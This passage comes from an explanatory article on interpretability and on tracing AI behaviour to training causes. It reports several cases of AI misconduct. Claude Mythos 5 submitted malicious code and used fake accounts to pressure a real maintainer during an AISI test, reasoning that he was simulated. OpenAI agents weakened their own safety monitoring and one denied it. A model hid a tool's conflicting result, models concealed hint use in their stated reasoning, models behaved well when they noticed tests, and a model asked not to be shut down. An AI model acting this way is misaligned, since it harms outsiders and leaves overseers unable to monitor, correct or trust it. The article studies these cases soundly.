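Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A common problem is that the researchers copy the attention pattern without explaining it. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active just after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step happened in attention. Anthropic has since begun to include attention in its graphs, though many questions about it remain open. An employer who asked a model to choose between applicant A and applicant B could run into the same problem.

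Error terms can also hide the cause of an output. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

The substitute may also reach the same result in a different way from the model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features in a model and measured the effect on others. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, but they were much less accurate for features many layers apart.

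### Turning an activation into sentences

Even when a graph works, a trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand it. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method whose results anyone can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to turn a single activation pattern into a few short paragraphs of English.

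A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation pattern and writes a text about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. If h is the original pattern and r is the rebuilt one, the reconstruction loss is

loss = average of |h − r|²,

where |h − r| is the distance between them. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to a small loss, and at the same time adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of the texts.

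Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / (average of |h − m|²),

where m is the average of all the activation patterns. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and using the text reduces it to 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

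The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained them on summaries that Claude had written. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so it was probably relying on the texts' meaning.

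The method takes too much compute to run on every token of a long conversation, because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation pattern. Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens to examine.

### Why did Claude report 491?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both methods to investigate an answer from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. In a test before the model's release, a user gave it a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. According to the system prompt, users could not see the tool's output, and the model should report results accurately. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result.

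The user got the right answer but a false impression of what the tool had found. The conversation alone doesn't show why. The model might have misread the tool's output, ignored it or set out to deceive the user.

| Method | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | The model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and went back to that answer. The texts mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where it reported the answer |
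| Attribution graph | "Ends in 91" features were active while the model read the problem. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's output. Both affected the final answer, but 91 had the stronger effect |

The researchers used the autoencoder to form a hypothesis and the graph to check it. Both methods indicated that the model had calculated the answer in advance. Their agreement is some evidence for this because the methods fail in different ways. A verbalizer can produce a plausible but false explanation, whereas a graph comes from calculating the effects of features on each other. The graph also corrected the autoencoder's texts, which suggested that the model had used its own answer instead of the tool's. It showed that the tool's result did influence the final answer but was outweighed.

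The evidence about deception is weaker. The texts mentioned deception only when the model was already giving its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph can't confirm this, since "ends in 91" could have outweighed "ends in 92" either way. It would also help to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether the model then reported 492.

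### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened in this way on a poem. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

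In Opus 4.6, the autoencoder's text for the line break also mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They gave both versions to the reconstructor and subtracted one set of rebuilt activations from the other. The difference, D, represents the change from rabbit to mouse. They then added it to the model's real activations at the line break:

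new h = h + s × |h| × D / |D|,

where s sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit". One version read, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the original activations outright with those rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. They suggest the plan may matter more at another layer, or be spread over several tokens.

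Even a partial success is evidence that the text describes something the model uses. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push may have made that word more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the model usually gave one although the user had asked for an odd number. The researchers then edited the text for one token of the system prompt, changing the reward it described to a penalty. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random push of the same kind had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and it didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

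### A false description can identify the right thing

The autoencoder's text for the poem also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as an example of the details the method invents.

Such inventions are common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For each autoencoder, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 per cent of the claims it made. In one test, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The autoencoder's text called him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two names sound a little like the real one, so the activations may have carried some information about it,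 but no reader could have recovered the name from the autoencoder's text.

The texts were still useful. Given only the autoencoder's text, another model chose the true continuation of the source from ten candidates about 97 to 99 per cent of the time. An unsupported claim may also be true of the model, which can infer things that the source doesn't state. But such inference is unlikely to explain why the texts gave one person three different names.

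Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation pattern, not that it describes the pattern correctly. A host can likewise direct everyone to the right guest by pointing out "the man drinking a martini", even if the man's glass contains water. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a measurement that fits this argument. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that its texts identified the right activation pattern among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but that simple probes were better than the texts at classifying the same patterns.

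More training doesn't necessarily make the texts more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders with the same recipe, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by using a second model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. They could do this only in a short final stage, because longer use made the texts vague. The method also works only for claims that the judge can check against the source, which excludes most claims about the model's reasoning.

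Researchers have to decide which parts of a text to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Anthropic therefore reads the texts for their themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. These rules of thumb come from claims about the source, so they may not hold for claims about what the model was doing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, but tests only whether the claim is true of the activations, not whether it describes how the model then uses them.

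### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can also describe a mechanism that doesn't exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many places without allowing for chance. If each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50.

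The paper reports a similar result from a version of BERT with random weights. The network had learned nothing, but a probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so the probe can learn which numbers go with words like "dreadful". Researchers have also found apparently meaningful features and circuits in random networks, using sparse autoencoders and several other methods.

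The paper recommends running the same analysis on random networks for comparison. Suppose a probe that looks for signs of "reliable applicant" is right 85 per cent of the time on a trained model. If it is right 80 per cent of the time on random copies, most of its success has nothing to do with what the model learned. The comparison also gives a simple statistical test. With B random copies, the smallest possible p-value is

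p = 1 / (B + 1).

If the trained model scores higher than each of 20 random copies, p is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. For large models, researchers can use comparisons that need less compute, such as randomising only one part of the network.

A result that passes this test shows that training made a difference, but not that the model uses what the probe found, so researchers still need interventions like the swap of Texas for California.

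### Many explanations for one behaviour

Even an explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different steps can compute this and always give the same answer. One way is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

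The task had only four possible inputs. The network had two inner layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the task by itself. They found 85 circuits that did it perfectly, and they could interpret each one as a sequence of logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

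Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms as explanations of the same network by changing its activations and checking whether its output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, so the test couldn't determine which explanation was right. The researchers could also locate the same algorithm in several parts of the network. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem either, because there was no single simplest one.

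It is unclear how serious this problem is in language models. In these experiments, larger networks had more possible explanations, but networks that learned several tasks at once tended to have fewer. Language models are large, but they also learn a huge number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

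Whether it matters that an output has more than one explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. If two explanations of why a model ranked a job applicant low both correctly predict how the rank would change with a different CV, the rejected applicant could use either.

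A developer who wants to change the ranking needs to know whether more than one circuit can produce it, because switching off one may have no effect if another can do the same job. Researchers have seen networks compensate for disabled parts in this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence and using more varied interventions to rule some out.

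### Does reading activations help to predict behaviour?

A correct explanation of an output should help people predict what would have changed that output. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Gemma and a smaller Qwen model. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, such as renaming "max" and "min", and estimated whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. In some trials, the agent could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations.

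None of the three tools made the agent's predictions more accurate. This held for agents from three companies, and when the researchers changed the instructions to try to get more out of the tools. Sometimes a tool gave a useful clue, but at other times it missed the cause or misled the agent.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's texts stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

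Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. They gave a small Qwen model 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, then one more with the mark beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they used the autoencoder's text to judge whether the mark had caused the error. Their improvements helped on most other tests but not on this one. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

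These results are evidence against relying on activation readings alone. Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, and they kept the agents from changing anything inside the model because that would have been close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Tools that read activations can also be useful when no one knows what to look for. In another Anthropic test, an AI auditor tried to discover the hidden motive of a model that had been deliberately misaligned, without seeing the model's training data. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools.

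An employer reading the texts might find signs that the model associates an unexplained two-year gap with prison, a link she may never have thought to test. She could then add an innocent reason for the gap to the CV and see whether the applicant's rank improves.

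## Can an unwanted behaviour be traced to its cause in training?

Even if the employer confirmed that her model links an unexplained gap in a CV with prison, she wouldn't know how the model learned this link. It might come from news stories in the pretraining text, a few careless fine-tuning examples or raters who preferred suspicious replies. She couldn't tell which from an account of what happens inside the model when it reads a CV.

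Researchers can sometimes trace an unwanted behaviour to its cause in training while knowing very little about the model's inner workings. In 1854, the London doctor John Snow similarly traced a cholera outbreak to a water pump by finding out where the victims had got their water, although he didn't know what organism caused the disease or how it harmed the body.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

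OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI didn't find them especially alarming.

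A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned them even more, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as the average response without that personality. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to use language playfully, which could explain some of this. But goblins were becoming more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them.

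During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. The investigators compared outputs from that training that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to score the outputs with creatures higher.

The outputs came from the same tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain this result. Differences in style might, because OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playful answers, which are more likely to contain a goblin. A stricter test would replace "little goblin" with "little problem" in a single answer and score it again. But it hardly matters for the spread of goblins whether the reward favoured the word itself or a style that tended to include it, because training would have reinforced both.

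The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the model also mentioned the creatures without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked how often it mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy personality to other settings. This inference is reasonable, but another change in training could have raised both rates. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would test the conclusion directly.

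OpenAI also inferred a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, so a rewarded tic can enter the data for later training and become more common. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search shows that the tics were in the fine-tuning data, but not how much the loop contributed to them. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which is consistent with the loop. But its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the original reward may also have affected it.

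OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It did not need to find out which neurons represent a goblin to do this. The changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction about goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. If goblins stop appearing in the output of models trained entirely after the changes, that will be better evidence for OpenAI's account than anything in the original investigation.

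### English questions, Russian answers

In another case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first examined the model's activations in these conversations with their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short texts. The texts suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native speaker of another language.

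In the conversation that ended in Russian, the word "vodka" in the prompt does not seem to have caused the switch. The autoencoder's texts referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

They then looked at five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the texts repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began to write in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The autoencoder's texts often contain made-up details, but if the languages had been made up too, there would be no reason for them to match the answer each time.

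The fixation was so persistent, and had so little basis in the prompts, that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty fine-tuning data. They guessed that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found training data that fit this description.

Such data would teach a model to look for clues about the user because using them lowers its loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prompt translated from Russian is paired with a Russian reply. A model that gives the reply's first token a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61 on that token. If a street name in the prompt hints at Moscow and the model uses this to raise the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Across many such pairs, training favours a model that can guess a user's first language from slight clues.

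Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the faulty data corroborated their hypothesis. Anthropic's summary for general readers says that the data caused the behaviour. This stronger claim is plausible, since the researchers predicted an unusual kind of mistake before finding it, but the conclusive test would be to remove the mismatched pairs, retrain the model and see whether the Russian answers disappear. A simple program could have found the pairs without access to the model's activations, but only after someone thought to look for them.

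### Searching the training text for a match

The most direct alternative to guessing the cause is to search the training text for whatever the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Olmo models, whose training data is public.

OLMoTrace looks for the longest runs of tokens in a reply that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, leaving out common phrases such as "on the other hand", and shows the user documents that contain them. This takes only a few seconds because it uses an index of the data built in advance. A user can often find out whether a model copied an odd date or a line of verse.

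But Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the documents their tool finds influenced the output. The model might have written the same sentence without training on the matching document, and a document can affect a reply without sharing a phrase with it. A search for "the nurse said that she" would return many pages, but no single page is responsible for the stereotype. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 worked out that City 50337 was Paris, but a search of its fine-tuning data would have found no document that says so. ChatGPT's goblins came from a reward rather than a piece of text, so a search for them would mostly return fairy tales.

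### What would change without one example?

To find out whether a document affected a model, developers could remove it, train the model again and compare the results. The larger Olmo 3 model took about eight weeks to train, so they can't do this for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

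Suppose that f is something we want to explain, such as the probability that a model gives to "she". If we remove one of n training examples, then

change in f ≈ (1/n) × g · H⁻¹v.

Here v lists how much the loss on the removed example changes when each weight changes slightly, and g lists the same for f. The Hessian, H, is a table of how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying v by H⁻¹, the inverse of H, estimates how the weights would shift without the example. They shift further in directions where the loss curves gently, because moving that way raises the loss on the remaining data less. The inner product of this shift with g estimates the change in f.

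As a small example, a model with a single weight w can be trained on the 100 invented sentences about nurses, 80 with "she" and 20 with "he". The model gives "she" the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.8 after training. Both g and H equal p(1 − p), or 0.16, so they cancel out. For a sentence with "she", v is p − 1, or −0.2, and for a sentence with "he", it is p, or 0.8.

| Sentence removed | Estimated change in p | True value of p after retraining |
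|---|---|---|
| One with "she" | −0.002 | 79/99 = 0.798 |
| One with "he" | +0.008 | 80/99 = 0.808 |

The estimates are almost exact. They also show that each sentence with "he" has four times the effect of each one with "she", because the model assigns it a lower probability. Removing a few unusual documents could therefore change a stereotype more than removing the same number of typical ones.

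This calculation is much harder for language models. For a model with 32 billion weights, H would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They studied several outputs, including a reply in which a model asked not to be shut down. The most influential texts for a small model shared phrases with the reply but were otherwise largely unrelated, while those for the largest model shared its themes, such as survival and machines with humanlike emotions. Influence was generally spread over many texts, so even an accurate method may not trace an output to a single text.

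In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence function estimates for neural networks often match poorly with what happens when researchers remove an example and retrain. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop before that. The estimates were closer to how the finished model would change if someone nudged it to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions much the same.

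*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested influence functions on fine-tuned language models and found that they did poorly in most settings. The researchers attribute this to the approximations used, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in a model's weights doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, found that no method was best on every task and that simpler techniques were sometimes competitive.

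Part of the difficulty is that people use these tools both to check whether a claim has a source, which requires finding a passage that states it, and to change the model, which requires finding a passage that influenced it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 160 billion tokens for the sources of facts that a model with 8 billion weights had stated. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact, but their influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction.

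Influence functions also assume a fixed set of training examples, but in reinforcement learning a change in the reward changes what the model writes and therefore what it learns from. OpenAI could find where the goblins came from because it had kept the model's outputs and their scores and could compare them.

### Replaying an incident

Researchers have had much less success tracing some of the most serious behaviour to its cause. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several of them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting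 incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described the project's maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident without an internet connection.

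During long tasks, models write summaries of their own earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on, with another model inventing the outside world's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

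After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs. A lack of information therefore can't explain the behaviour.

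Järviniemi and colleagues think a better explanation is "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They listed 15 clearly bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so the cause was not a lack of ability. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. This last piece of evidence is slightly weakened by the fact that the researchers knew the maintainer was real, and so may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for that conclusion.

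They also put eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
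| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom scored zero, but GPT-5.5 might do worse if the attack were easier. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

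### What in training made Mythos 5 do this?

The replays concern what the model does with evidence, not how training produced that behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that draw convenient conclusions, because such models complete more tasks. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

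Anthropic has that information and still couldn't find a definitive cause. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four similar incidents from its own testing. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found the same "biased reasoning", in which the model explained away signs that it was on the real internet, and searched the training records for its source.

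If reinforcement learning had been rewarding biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common as training went on. A classifier found mild forms of it, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 per cent late in training. In about 0.025 per cent of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These episodes also became less common over time, and were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The declines are evidence against training having steadily rewarded the behaviour, but a falling average could hide a few tasks that did reward it.

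The model was right in those tasks, because the websites were fake. Anthropic suspects that a model trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude that it is in one whenever it is unsure. If so, the training data taught the model a habit that is dangerous outside training, even though it did no harm during it.

Anthropic's most informative evidence comes from comparing two branches of the same training run. Midway through, some training tasks were impossible by design, and the model earned a reward only for accepting this and stopping. Anthropic dropped these tasks from the version it released, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy and because employees found the version without them more usable. A model later graded each version's reasoning in 12 test scenarios for bias, from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased.

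| Version | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Branch with more of the alignment tasks | 2.8 |

Anthropic now calls dropping the tasks a mistake. The comparison is good evidence that more of this training would have helped, although the released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, which may account for part of the difference. But the comparison doesn't show where the biased reasoning came from. The model scored highest at the point where the branches separated, so the cause came before that point.

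Newer Anthropic models attack much less often, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic's September assessment credits better training. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer models are much more likely to suspect that someone is testing their alignment, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test might not behave well elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison of branches doesn't settle the disagreement, because training on alignment tasks could make a model better at recognising alignment tests.

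### Two cases without an explanation

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. The company thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

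An over-persistent agent would remove anything that kept it from finishing a task, whether or not it was a monitor. Researchers could test this explanation by replaying the cases with a different obstacle, such as a slow backup program. An agent that is merely too persistent should disable the backup about as readily as the monitor, so leaving the backup alone would be evidence against over-persistence.

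Rare behaviour is harder to investigate than goblins, which OpenAI could count across all of ChatGPT's responses. If an agent does something once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in N runs is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ,

and N has to be about 300,000 before this reaches 95 per cent. Starting each replay just before the critical moment, as AISI did, can make the behaviour far more frequent and the experiment affordable. That still only identifies the circumstances in which the agent does it. To find the cause in training, OpenAI would need something to compare, such as an earlier version of the model that leaves the monitoring alone, or a branch of training without a suspected reward.

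## Can a model say why it gave an answer?

People can ask an agent why it weakened its own monitoring, but one of the two OpenAI agents falsely denied having done so. Asking is still the most common way to seek an explanation for a model's output, because it takes seconds and requires no access to the weights or training data. A model will nearly always give a fluent answer, but it is hard to know whether that answer has anything to do with what happened inside the model.

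Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out its last digit separately. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. A likely reason is that it learned to describe addition from people's explanations, and nothing in its training required the description to match its own method.

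*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four requirements for a model's report on its own internal state to be genuine. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate but may only be repeating something it learned in training. The report must also draw on the model's activations and not just on text it has already written, since anyone could read that text and reach the same conclusion. Lastly, the model must register the state before reporting it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love", it may write "I am thinking about love" simply because that word has become likely.

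### Do models admit to using a hint?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by planting hints in questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work of this kind. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing details to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed them without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

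Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted the answer as influenced. The measure of faithfulness is

faithfulness = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

The faithfulness rate was 70 per cent overall, ranging from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied considerably with the kind of hint, but larger models were not clearly more faithful.

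| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently.

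The measured rate at which models acknowledge an influence depends heavily on how researchers judge acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) graded the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement in 74 per cent of them. The rate rose to 83 per cent when a panel of three models also reviewed the cases the search had missed, and was 70 per cent when a single, stricter model did the grading. For the professor hint, the search and panel together gave 97 per cent and the stricter model 54. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but often without treating the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness by one method and seventh by another.

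*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that much of the reasoning that fails these tests is incomplete, not unfaithful. The researchers had three models answer the same questions many times, and measured how often at least one of several pieces of reasoning mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, the figure for one small Google model and the professor hint was close to 90 per cent. But if each piece of reasoning has a probability q of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 does is

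1 − (1 − q)¹⁶,

which is already 89 per cent when q is only 13 per cent. The result is good evidence that the model can put the influence into words, but someone who reads a single explanation will often not see it. For a rejected job applicant, the missing reason may be the only one that matters.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 88 per cent of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 29 per cent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the admission. However, final answers usually leave out most of the reasoning, so ordinary summarising could also explain the gap.

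A model's written reasoning may not determine its answer. Young cites an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

### Rewards and tests that go unmentioned

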